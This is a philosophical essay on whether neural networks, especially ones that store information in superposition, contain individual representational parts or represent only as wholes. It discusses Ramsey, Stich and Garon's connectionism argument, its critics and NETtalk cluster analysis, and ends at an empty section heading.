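# Representing without representations: do superposed neural networks contain representational parts?

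## What it is to represent something, and what it is to contain a representation

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. The same units and connections usually take part in almost everything the network does. One trained network may sort photographs into thousands of categories, or complete sentences on thousands of topics, without separate units and connections for each. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a network contains representations, meaning inner items that each stand for something in particular. Some hold that it does. Others allow that the network as a whole represents the world, but deny that it has parts that do so individually. The dispute took shape around 1990 in the debate over connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with neural networks. It has come back with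 interpretability research, in which researchers try to work out how trained AI systems arrive at their outputs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces neural networks as simplified models of the brain, in which units correspond to neurons and numbers called weights measure the strength of the connections between them. Each unit has a level of activity, called its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the results and, in most designs, applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer feed into the next. A layer's activations also define a point in its activation space, which has one axis for each unit. Training adjusts the weights gradually until the outputs are good enough. After that, the weights normally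 stay fixed while the activations change with every input. We can therefore look for representations in both the activations and the weights.

### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing in the system that carries the content, from the content itself, which is what the vehicle is about. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses the example of a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of one neuron or a pattern across a population. In a neural network, it might be the activation of a unit, or a region or direction in activation space. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that a vehicle must have the function of encoding its content, and so of driving appropriate behaviour. So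 a state that merely tends to occur when dogs are nearby is not yet a vehicle for *dog*.

The distinction is easy to lose in interpretability research because "feature", the field's favourite word, can mean either what a network represents or the part of the network that represents it. The same essay gives examples from two influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) describe features as things inside a network that weights connect, and elsewhere as things the network detects, such as the eyes and whiskers of a cat. Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly mean properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog snout, but occasionally mean directions in activation space. As a result, two research questions get confused. Whether a vision model represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content. Which layer, unit or direction does the representing is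 a question about vehicles. A researcher can be confident about the content without knowing the vehicle, or even while doubting that there is a separate one.

Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" more loosely, for any intermediate pattern of activation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, defend this as good engineering shorthand, but object when people move from it to claims about what a model represents in the philosophers' sense. In that sense, a state usually must both track some aspect of the world and play the right kind of role in the system. The looser sense would leave nothing to argue about, since every network with a middle layer would contain representations by definition.

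### The chess program and its queen

A description in terms of content can fit a system even when no vehicle in the system carries that content. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) starts from the best-known illustration, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett had heard the designer of one chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful because opponents can usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett reports that none of the program's explicit representations amounts to "I should get my queen out early".

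Cummins begins by warning against looking for a system's representations in the text of its program, because a running system can build representations that don't appear there. The same warning applies to neural networks. Suppose a chess program has a rule to adopt, in circumstances of type C, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If C usually comes up in the opening, when the highest-rated piece is the queen, the running system will regularly construct the goal of deploying the queen. This system contains an ordinary representation, and Cummins sets the case aside as boring. He is interested in a system that never constructs or uses such a goal and still brings its queen out.

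Cummins describes several ways for that to happen. The program might evaluate its least valuable pieces first and get to the queen only when it finds no acceptable move for the others. Its designers had the middle and end game in mind when they wrote the scoring of moves, so the scoring favours aggression, few opening moves score well, and the program reaches the queen too soon. Or the cause might lie partly outside the machine. The program uses weak tactics for controlling the centre, good opponents respond in similar ways, and in the resulting positions only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins compares this to driving directions made up of lefts, rights and a parked car, which will get you to his house without stating its location.

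Cummins also considers a chess program that contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" and simply executes it. He doesn't count this as a belief. Executing a rule, he argues, gives a system a disposition to behave in a certain way, much as a rubber band has a disposition to stretch when pulled. A belief would have to be available as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence, and the instruction is neither. The program does not represent the rule about the queen, though it does represent the positions of the pieces, since it builds and stores a record of them for later use.

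So the designer's remark fits several machines with different insides. The rest of this report depends on the distinction between representing and containing a representation. A whole system *represents*, in the wide sense, when it is in a condition, or has an ability, that we can correctly describe as being about something. A *representation* is a part or state inside the system that carries a content and that the system uses because it carries that content. Good performance may be excellent evidence that a system represents without showing whether it contains any representations. This vocabulary is not standard. The philosopher John Haugeland, for example, uses "representing" for the role that an individual item plays, so that to be a representation is to have that role.

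Dennett is happy to judge such descriptions by their usefulness. Cummins agrees that they are common and useful, but he doubts that we should use them without asking how they relate to what the system explicitly represents. Cummins seems to be right, because a description can fit two programs equally well until circumstances change. Against weak opponents who never exploit the bad tactics in the centre, the program whose queen came out because of its opponents' replies may well keep it at home, while the program with the built-in instruction will still bring it out.

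Rowlands (2012), in *Representing Without Representations*, draws a related distinction between the problem of representation and the apparatus of representations that philosophers devised to solve it. The problem, roughly, is how a physical thing can be about anything, or get anything right or wrong. Rowlands argues that this problem would remain even if we gave up the apparatus. He also thinks it far too crude to ask whether cognition involves representations. In *Arguing about representation*, Rowlands (2017) goes further and argues that the question is in all likelihood spurious and that attempts to settle it have no practical or theoretical use. That may well be fair to the general question about cognition, but it is less convincing about a particular trained network, where someone who claims to have found a representation can try removing it and see what happens.

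Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, respond to a more radical proposal, that a science of intelligent behaviour might drop the notion of inner representation altogether. They argue that some problems are "representation-hungry" because they require an agent to reason about things that are absent or merely possible, or to respond to a property whose instances have no simple physical feature in common. In such cases, they say, some inner state has to stand in for what the senses do not supply. Later critics dispute this. Even if Clark and Toribio are right, their argument shows only that something inside the system must act as a stand-in, not that each content has a part of its own. They themselves favour a continuum of kinds and degrees of representation over a strict division between systems that represent and systems that do not.

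### Distributed contents and two kinds of superposition

The contrast matters for neural networks because of how they hold information. In the simplest arrangement, each content has its own unit, say one for *dog* and one for *car*. A content is *distributed* when many units carry it and each of those units also helps to carry others. Distribution alone does not threaten the idea of inner representations, because the pattern of activity for *dog* can differ sharply from the pattern for *car* even if every unit takes part in both.

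*Superposed storage* is a more radical kind of sharing, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder put it at the centre of his account of distributed representation in the early 1990s. Here a network keeps several contents or abilities in one and the same set of weights. A very small network is enough to show how this works. Take four input units that feed a single output unit, whose activation is just the weighted sum of its inputs. The network has to learn two responses:

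- for the input a1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, the output 1
- for the input a2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, the output −1

A simple learning rule is to multiply each input pattern by the output it calls for and add the result to the weights. The pair with a1 contributes (½, ½, ½, ½). The pair with a2 contributes (−½, ½, −½, ½). Their sum is

w = a1 − a2 = (0, 1, 0, 1).

The weighted sum is ½ + ½ = 1 for a1 and −½ − ½ = −1 for a2, so both answers are exactly right. This works because the two input patterns are at right angles, which means that the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. Each contribution therefore doesn't affect the answer for the other pattern.

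No single weight is the memory of either pair. The first and third weights are zero because the two pairs' contributions cancelled there. The second and fourth weights are 1, and each pair contributed half of each value. Cutting the second connection shrinks the outputs to ½ and −½, which damages both memories equally.

The sharing also shows up when the network receives an input from outside the training set. The pattern (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 overlaps each stored pattern by 0.5, so the network's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Both memories contribute to this output, in equal and opposite amounts, and the network has no switch that could have activated one without the other.

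The two memories may still exist separately. Someone who knows what the network learned can subtract the contribution of the second pair, which leaves the weights (½, ½, ½, ½). These still give 1 for a1 but now give 0 for a2, so the subtraction removes one memory without disturbing the other, which deleting a weight could not do. But nobody could work out what to subtract from the weights alone, because the same rule would also have produced (0, 1, 0, 1) if the network had been taught to output 1 for (0, 1, 0, 0) and 1 for (0, 0, 0, 1). The example is therefore compatible with treating each contribution as a part of the network or as only a step in a calculation.

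Interpretability researchers use "superposition" in a different sense. *Feature superposition* means encoding more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, along directions that are not at right angles. Williams and colleagues credit the idea to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 paper and describe the directions as almost orthogonal. A space with a hundred dimensions has room for only a hundred directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more if they only need to be nearly at right angles.

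The smallest case needs two units and three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1 and a measurement along each of the other two gives −½. Setting negative values to zero removes this interference. If two features are active together at strength 1, each measures only ½. If all three are, they cancel and both units are at zero. Packing features this way is worthwhile only when few of them are active at the same time.

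Superposed storage and feature superposition are independent, though people who move between the philosophical and the technical literature can easily confuse them. The four-weight network has superposed storage but no feature superposition, since its two patterns are at right angles in a space with more dimensions than they need. The two-unit layer can have feature superposition without superposed storage. If three input units feed it, one for each feature, then each weight serves only one feature, even though the features share the units. Large trained networks may well have both. Still, a method that separates the directions in a layer's activity does not thereby separate what the weights store, and success at one of these tasks is no evidence of success at the other.

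### What a representational part would have to do

Calling a network's inner states representations takes more than showing that they help to make the network useful. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) objects that many writers now use the word for little more than an inner state that has some causal relevance. Any mechanism has inner states that respond to its inputs, so on this usage nobody could even imagine a theory of the mind without representations, and the claim that the mind works by means of them would no longer be interesting or open to being false. Ramsey therefore requires anyone who posits a representation in a physical system to explain what it does there that amounts to functioning as a representation. He calls this the *job description challenge*.

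In *Demands on a representational theory*, the book's opening chapter, he compares this to a biologist who reports a pump in some organic process but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it absorbs a certain chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so this sounds more like a sponge. Similarly, a state that only passes a signal along is a relay, even if a theorist calls it a representation.

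Ramsey separates this challenge from the better-known problem of where content comes from, with the example of a compass. The needle can have magnetic north as its content because its position depends on magnetic north, but it functions as a representation because somebody reads it to find the way. One could understand the magnetism perfectly without knowing that the compass is used for navigating.

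The compass has a reader with a mind, but a theory of the mind, or of a network, cannot put such a reader inside the system. As Dennett pointed out, an inner reader would need beliefs and goals of its own, so the explanation would be circular or never end. A theorist can therefore fail either by tacitly assuming an interpreter or by weakening the requirements for representing until mere relays meet them and representations turn up everywhere.

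In Ramsey's view, one has to show that describing an inner element as a representation has some explanatory benefit. Showing that the description is possible isn't enough, because any physical thing can be described in representational terms. Even a rock can be said to act on a belief that it should stay very still. Nor can we require that the description be necessary, because we could always describe the thing in terms of physics instead. Ramsey concedes that deciding whether there is an explanatory benefit takes a judgment call. This is a real weakness, because two careful people could agree on every fact about a mechanism and still disagree about whether its job is representational enough. We can make the requirement more definite by breaking it into five tests.

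**It can be told apart from others.** Landau and Keren say that any robust claim about representation requires identifying the vehicles that carry the content. A vehicle does not need its own location. It can be a pattern across a thousand units, provided there is some way to detect the pattern other than by inferring it from the network's behavior. A stricter version of the test requires items to be functionally discrete, which means that each can be active, idle, added or removed separately from the others of its kind. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon based their 1990 argument about connectionism and belief on this stricter version.

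**It has its own causal role.** A state can reliably correlate with some property of the input even if nothing later in the network uses it. The natural check is to change the state, hold the rest as steady as possible, and see whether behaviour changes in a way that fits the supposed content. Fred Dretske asks that a representation's content be relevant to its effects, but on many theories content depends on history or on relations to distant things, which do not themselves act on anything inside a machine. Ramsey describes a weaker requirement that many philosophers have settled for, which is that the causal role of the states must correspond to their contents, so that their interactions make sense. For example, if I believe that P, and that if P then Q, these two states should tend to produce the belief that Q.

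**It can be wrong.** A representation of a dog should be able to occur when there is no dog. This is hard to secure because of what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren explain it with a state usually caused by dogs but sometimes by a horse in poor light. We would like to call the second case an error, but if a state's content is whatever causes it, this state means "dog, or horse in poor light" and is correct in both cases. Causes also don't settle whether the state is about the dog or the pattern of light the dog reflects.

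An influential reply is that the state is about dogs because its function is to respond to dogs. In older versions, the function comes from evolution, which would leave artificial systems with no contents. Nicholas Shea's version also allows functions that arise through learning and design, and Landau and Keren see it as a way to extend the account to language models. A state therefore passes the test if training or use gives some independent reason to say that it was active and mistaken.

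**Citing it explains something.** Cummins imagines two repair programs. One has in its memory the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". The other instead has the belief that if the appliance isn't plugged in, it won't start. Both will end up checking the plug, but the program with the belief has to work out what to do, so we should expect it to be slower and to make different kinds of mistake. Knowing which item a program contains therefore lets us predict something we couldn't predict from the shared behaviour alone. Attributing a belief to the rock gives us no comparable prediction.

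**Its description is projectible.** This test concerns the predicate an investigator uses to say what the part is or does. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support predictions about new ones. The term comes from Nelson Goodman, who introduced the problem of telling which predicates are projectible in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using the invented colour word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that any emerald first examined after the date will be blue. We all expect it to be green, and of the two predicates only "green" is projectible.

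Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. If we had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, we would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it, and words that apply to the same things, in many past predictions.

Labels for the states of a neural network have no such history. An investigator who finds a unit active on every dog in a test set may call it a dog detector, but "dog if in this test set, lorry otherwise" fits the evidence just as well. Nobody would propose that label, but an investigator might keep adding clauses, saying that the unit responds to dogs, some horses and one kind of carpet, until the description covers every recorded case. Such a list can be accurate for every input already tried and still provide no basis for predicting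 how the unit will respond to the next one.

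## The view that a superposed network represents only as a whole

Some philosophers think that a network represents only as a whole, and that no unit, weight or group of weights inside it has a content of its own. The best-known argument for this view is in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argue that if a certain kind of neural-network model of memory is correct, then people have no beliefs, but they take no position on whether such models are correct. The claim about parts is one step in this argument, and it could be true even if the rest of the argument fails.

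### What they think common sense requires of a belief

Ramsey and colleagues treat our everyday way of explaining behaviour as a theory, usually called folk psychology. Its basic entities are *propositional attitudes*, which are beliefs, desires, memories and other states directed at something that could be true or false, such as that the train is late. They hold that folk psychology is committed to *propositional modularity*, the thesis that these attitudes are functionally discrete, have contents, and help cause other attitudes and behaviour.

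The way we talk about forgetting illustrates discreteness. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also think that one belief can be active while another is not. Suppose the butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would let him conclude that the butler is lying. We normally assume that there is a fact about whether he used one of them or both.

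Many older models of memory fit this description. A semantic network, which despite its name is not a neural network, stores each proposition as a node with labelled links to the concepts involved. Deleting one node removes one proposition and leaves the others intact, and a search can finish without activating the node for "cats have paws".

Three features set apart the models that Ramsey and colleagues have in mind. The models spread information widely over their weights and biases (a bias is a number that a unit adds to its weighted sum). Their hidden units, the ones between input and output, have no natural reading as symbols. Their designers offer them as accounts of thinking itself, not of the hardware on which some symbol-using system runs. The question about parts depends on whether the network actually runs such a system, not on how anyone presents the model.

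### Two networks and one extra sentence

To make the argument concrete, Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It had to classify sixteen sentences about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. Eight input units receive a code for the animal, and the other eight receive a code for what the sentence attributes to it. An output near 1 counts as "true" and an output near 0 as "false". Here are some of the codes:

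| Sentence | Units 1–8 | Units 9–16 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have gills | 11001100 | 00000011 | false |
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 | true |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

They trained the network by backpropagation, a standard method that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. They stopped when its output was consistently above 0.9 for each true sentence and below 0.1 for each false one. Network A also correctly classified two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. They then trained Network B in the same way, with "Fish have eggs" added as a seventeenth sentence.

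Ramsey and colleagues accept that Network A has stored the information that dogs have fur, but deny that any distinct part or state of it represents this. The network has four hidden units, too few to have a separate one for each sentence. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and five biases, and many of these help to produce each answer. For example, all three animal codes begin with two ones, so the eight weights leading from the first two input units contribute to the answer for every sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a role in a given answer. If Clouseau's memory works like this, there may be no fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

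Comparing the two networks does not reveal where Network B stores its extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues report that the differences are many and widespread, and don't correspond to anything like an added belief. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because networks that start from different weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same thing. Ramsey and colleagues don't describe a second network trained on the original sixteen sentences, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the seventeenth. The order of the hidden units is also arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the leftmost unit in one network to have the same function as the leftmost unit in the other.

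The published codes let us add the extra proposition to Network A by hand. Input units 9 and 10 are off in all sixteen original sentences, so the weights from them do not affect those answers. In the second half of the code, "Fish have fins" switches on units 13 and 14, while "Fish have eggs" switches on 9, 10 and 13. For each hidden unit, we can set the weight from unit 9 equal to the weight from unit 14, and the weight from unit 10 to zero. Every hidden unit then receives the same total for both sentences, so the network answers "true" to "Fish have eggs". The sixteen original answers stay the same, both after this change and after we restore the old weights to undo it.

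This shows that someone who knows enough about a network can sometimes change one answer at a time, even though nothing in the trained weights looks like a list of propositions. It doesn't refute the view, because it relies on two input units that happened to be free. It is also hard to say that the eight altered weights are about eggs, since the network would now give the same answer to any question about eggs as to the same question about fins.

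Ramsey and colleagues discuss the objection that networks may have a discrete encoding that nobody has noticed. A computer, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence alone. They concede that they cannot rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they think the critic must show that it is likely. That was reasonable in 1990, when nobody had much to offer in reply, but it makes their conclusion about parts provisional.

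Ramsey and colleagues also have an argument from projectibility, which Fodor suggested to them. Folk psychology treats "believes that dogs have fur" as a projectible predicate, meaning that we expect people who share this belief to be alike in ways that support predictions. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would a network trained on a few more or a few fewer sentences. There is no limit to the number of such networks. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks share no projectible feature that connectionist theory can describe, and the theory can only give an open-ended list of alternative sets of weights.

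Two small networks are too little evidence for the argument's conclusion. Networks with quite different weights may still group their inputs in similar ways, and defenders of activation patterns have used cluster analysis to look for such similarities. Ramsey later became more inclined to agree with his critics about projectibility and revised his earlier claims.

### No beliefs, or no parts with single contents

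Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the route from these networks to the conclusion that there are no beliefs:

1. The network has no functionally discrete, identifiable substructures that represent individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition cannot plausibly play a causal role in the network's computation.
3. Folk psychology implies that particular beliefs do play causal roles on particular occasions.
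4. So if networks of this kind are the best models of human thought, folk psychology is false.

Egan accepts step 1, the narrower claim about parts, for a wide range of distributed networks, but she rejects the move to step 2. Step 2 would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete substructure to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that. Egan adds that a state can be distinct at one level of description without being distinct at the level below. For example, geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a distinct cause of the disease, even though the complex of chemical structures that realises the gene may have no special importance in biochemistry.

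This comparison supports the claim that the network has beliefs more than the claim that it has representational parts. Geneticists can find out who carries the gene without waiting to see who falls ill, but we can tell that Network A has stored "Dogs have fur" only by checking its answer or working out what the answer would be. Egan may well be right that the network's stored information is causally effective, but we still have no way to pick out the item that carries any one piece of it.

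Egan also replies that folk psychology has no commitments about how the brain or any other system realises beliefs. On this *minimalist* reading, beliefs are inner states with contents and with characteristic causes and effects. The reading leaves open whether discrete computational states, large stretches of brain or some kind of soul-stuff realise them. Egan points out that children have the concepts of belief and desire by six or seven, and that there is no evidence that they also have views about how such states are realised. Even on this reading, if Martian scientists moved a robot's limbs and mouth by remote control, the robot's behaviour would not come from beliefs of its own, however human it seemed.

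Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that there are no objective grounds for thinking that ordinary people regard beliefs as inner causes of behaviour. If that is right, even step 3, which Egan does not challenge, is doubtful.

In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents Ramsey and colleagues with a dilemma. If common sense requires only that some machinery makes it true that people have beliefs, connectionism couldn't refute it. If it also requires that machinery to be made up of discrete, meaningful pieces, connectionism might refute it, but Bogdan finds no good evidence for this requirement. I can say that David believes the sand is hot even if David is a small child or a chimpanzee and has not put the thought into words. Because the description fits such different believers, we are unlikely to learn much from it about how any of them work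 inside.

I find this persuasive about common sense, but it does nothing to bring the parts back.

If Egan and Bogdan are right, we can still say that a network believes that dogs have fur, whatever we find inside it. So even if this description is true, we can't infer that something inside the network carries that content. Their defence of belief is therefore compatible with the view that networks represent only as wholes.

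Network A's lack of recognisable symbols shows at most that its task doesn't require them, not that people manage without them. A theory of the mind could include both beliefs and mechanisms of this kind.

Some critics suggested that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activity on the network's four hidden units when it receives that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reject this proposal because beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with a great many other things, whereas a network has at most one pattern of activation at a time. This is a good reason not to call the pattern a belief, but it doesn't rule out that the pattern is a representation, because representations can be brief.

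Other critics identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that the network's dispositions are functionally inseparable, so we can't make sense of one being active while another is inactive.

### Whether contents that share weights can act separately

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, a reply from the 1990s, Forster and Saidel attack the assumption behind this answer. As they put it, the assumption is that if the units and connections that encode one representation are causally active, then so is every other representation they encode. Their counterexample is what Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey replied that the counterexample needs features that are both causally discrete and truly distributed, and that the network has none.

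Ramsey's complaint applies to the hand-made addition of "Fish have eggs". The eight altered weights can act separately only because none of the original sentences uses them. The weights that the sentences share are as entangled as before.

The four-weight network from the previous section is a harder case for him. It stores two pairs, and the contribution of the second pair, (−½, ½, −½, ½), is spread over all four weights. When the network receives the input a1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, this contribution adds −¼, ¼, −¼ and ¼ to the output, which sum to zero. The second memory therefore has no effect on the output, even though every weight that holds it is in use. When the network receives a2, the same memory produces the whole output. So a memory distributed over shared weights can still affect the output on some occasions and not on others.

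Ramsey could reply that having four effects that cancel out is different from having no effect. The example also depends on inputs at right angles, which a realistic network rarely receives. It shows only that sharing weights does not by itself prevent contents from having separate effects. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether anyone can split the weights of a large trained network in a similar way.

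### Weights as dispositions

People who accept that a network has no separate item for each thing it knows sometimes say that its weights represent this knowledge *tacitly*. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey argues that this kind of tacit representation is only a disposition. Network A would give a high output if it received the code for "Dogs have fur", and its weights explain why. But nothing in the network uses a record of that fact. If producing the right response is enough for the weights to represent the fact, it is hard to see why Cummins's rubber band doesn't tacitly represent how to stretch.

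One important difference is that the network, unlike the rubber band, was trained. Backpropagation adjusted its weights in response to errors about dogs, cats and fish, which gives us a reason to say that the network is supposed to get these things right and has made a mistake when it doesn't. But these were errors in the network's output. They give us a standard for its answers but don't establish what any particular weight is supposed to be about, so the whole network can be wrong about dogs even if no part of it can.

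Garfield, in *Intention (Doing Away with Mental Representation)*, rejects inner representations on much more general grounds. He regards mental representation as a metaphor that is no longer useful. A representation in the literal sense stands in for something absent, as a photograph stands in for grandchildren who are away. If the grandchildren are in the room, we can see them directly. An inner image would not help, since something would then have to perceive the image. Garfield doesn't deny that we have beliefs or that thoughts are about things. He calls this aboutness *intending*, and argues that inner states can make it possible by guiding our dealings with an object, without standing in for it.

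One of Garfield's targets is the philosopher Andy Clark, who allows highly distributed inner states to count as representations if they have the function of carrying information and belong to a suitable system of such states. Garfield objects that the states by which a sunflower follows the sun would meet these conditions, although Clark places the sunflower below the threshold for representation. Garfield thinks that more information and more complex processing make the intending more sophisticated but do not produce a stand-in.

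Thinking about absent or abstract things seems to require stand-ins, as Clark and Toribio argued. Garfield agrees, but he finds the stand-ins in public language. He thinks that all representation depends on conventions, just as a cheque can stand for money only because we have banks and rules for using cheques. On his view, we think about something absent by thinking about words, and the words represent it.

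On this view, the only representations involved in Network A are the English sentences that Ramsey and colleagues encoded as input and the "true" or "false" that they read from the output, and the network itself contains none. However, Garfield's argument doesn't depend on shared weights, so it would apply equally to a machine with a separate component for every proposition. It also depends on a demanding definition of representation, which requires a convention. If a representation is instead a part that a system uses because of its content, it needs no convention. Garfield's more modest point, that carrying information about something is not enough to stand in for it, holds on either definition.

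### Deep learning models as idealised models

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, defends a more cautious claim about modern networks with many layers. He distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, representations are mechanisms that have identifiable effects on behaviour or help to achieve some goal. Duede thinks it is trivial that deep learning models are representational in this sense, which is close to the loose usage that Ramsey objects to. Duede asks instead about the relational sense, in which a scientific model represents its *target*, the part of the world it models.

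Scientific models can do this in more or less detail. In a *fine-grained* model, most of the components correspond to some aspect of the target. Duede's example is a linear regression:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + ε

If y is the price of a house and x₁ is its floor area, then β₁ is the difference in price that goes with an extra square metre when the other listed factors stay the same. The last term, ε, is the part of the price that the model leaves unexplained. We can state the meaning of nearly every symbol separately.

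*Highly idealised* models are at the other extreme. Duede describes lattice gas automata, which physicists have used to study how liquids and gases flow. In these models, time advances in steps and everything happens on a two-dimensional grid. They capture large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who took the grid as a description of what fluids are made of would draw false conclusions. Such a model represents a fluid even though many of its components correspond to nothing in the fluid.

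Duede argues that scientists are justified, at most, in treating deep learning models as highly idealised. Such a model has a target because we interpret its inputs and outputs as facts about something, such as an athlete's height, weight and points per game. We can inspect every number in between, but this doesn't tell us what high-level rules the network follows or how its weights implement them. Duede therefore concludes that the available evidence does not support a general belief that units, layers or weights represent individual aspects of the target.

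This version of the whole-system view is a claim about evidence, which makes it easier to defend. Duede acknowledges that the opacity of these models doesn't show that detailed correspondences are absent. His claim also allows exceptions, because researchers might establish what one component of a model represents without being able to interpret most of the rest. He was writing in March 2023, before much of the work in which researchers claim to have found interpretable features in large language models. A sceptic today has to examine that work in detail rather than appeal to opacity alone.

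### What a whole-system reading can deliver

Someone who gives up on representational parts can still interpret a network. The philosopher David Chalmers argues for *propositional interpretability*, which means interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes such as belief and desire. One of its goals is to log a system's attitudes over time. Such a log requires facts about the system that settle what it believes, but these could be facts about the whole network, so the log doesn't require a separate part for each entry.

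A log for Network A would record that it accepts "Dogs have fur" and rejects "Cats have gills". It would also include "Cats have legs", which nobody taught the network. We could use the log to predict the network's answers and list its mistakes, which would be enough for many purposes.

We could test whether the answer about cats' legs depends on having learned that dogs have legs by training new networks without the sentence about dogs and seeing whether they answer differently. We would learn what difference the training example made, but not what happens in the finished network when it produces the answer, which is the kind of thing we wanted to know about Clouseau.

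The log would also be of little help in correcting one false belief without affecting the others, because it would not show which weights to change. Nor would it settle what a network believes when its answers conflict. Suppose a larger network answers that fish have legs when we phrase the question one way and that they don't when we phrase it another way. If there were an inner item with this content, we could check whether it was active in both cases. Without one, we have to choose between the answers based on the network's other behaviour, or accept that it has no definite belief.

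## The view that patterns of activation are the representations

Ramsey and colleagues looked for separate beliefs in a network's weights and found none. Some critics think they should have looked at patterns of activity across the network's hidden units. On this view, those patterns are the network's representational parts, and we identify them by where they lie in activation space.

### Cluster analysis and NETtalk

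The standard example is NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) gave it seven letters at a time and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. The other six provide context, which the network needs because the "a" in "gave" sounds different from the "a" in "have". Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. The network has 18,629 weights, counting an adjustable threshold for every unit.

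The output units stand for features of speech, such as voicing and vowel height, and for stress and syllable boundaries. Sejnowski and Rosenberg took the network's answer to be the phoneme, or basic speech sound, whose code was closest in direction to the output. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's informal speech, the network chose the right phoneme 95 per cent of the time. It scored 78 per cent on the next 439 words from the same child, which were not in its training data. No single weight or unit was essential, and random changes of up to 0.5 to every weight made little difference, even though the average size of a weight was only 0.8.

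Cluster analysis looks for order in the activity of the hidden units. It has four steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed, run words through the network, and record the activity of all 80 hidden units for each letter.
2. Sort the records by letter-to-sound pairing, such as "c" pronounced /k/, and average the records for each pairing. Every pairing now has one point in an 80-dimensional space.
3. Measure the distance between every two points and join the closest two into a group.
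4. Treat that group as a single point, join the closest two again, and continue until only one group remains.

The order of the joins gives a tree. To see how to read it, take an invented network with two hidden units and these four averages:

| Pairing | Average activity |
|---|---|
| "a" as in "have" | (0.8, 0.3) |
| "e" as in "bed" | (0.7, 0.2) |
| "t" as in "top" | (0.2, 0.7) |
| "d" as in "dog" | (0.2, 0.9) |

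The "a" and the "e" are 0.14 apart, so they join first. The "t" and the "d" join next, at 0.20. The midpoints of these two groups are 0.78 apart, so the last join is much longer than the others. From the top, the tree divides first into vowels and consonants. The length of the last join matters because the procedure produces a tree for any set of points, including random ones.

NETtalk's own tree also divides sounds first into vowels and consonants, then into finer groups of similar sounds. The network has no vowel unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, training produced two characteristic patterns across all the hidden units. A difference spread over this many units can be large even if it is hard to see in any one of them. If two average patterns differ by only 0.1 on each of 80 units, the distance between them is √(80 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.89, almost as much as switching one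 unit from fully off to fully on would produce.

NETtalk's trainers did not label which sounds were vowels, but they chose output features such as vowel height, so the codes for vowels and consonants already differed. This makes the network's separation of vowels from consonants less surprising. More importantly, Sejnowski and Rosenberg built networks that performed and learned alike but differed completely in their weights and in how single units responded, and cluster analysis found similar groupings in these networks. These groupings are a candidate for the shared projectible feature that Ramsey and colleagues thought such networks lacked.

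### Clusters, beliefs and projectible predicates

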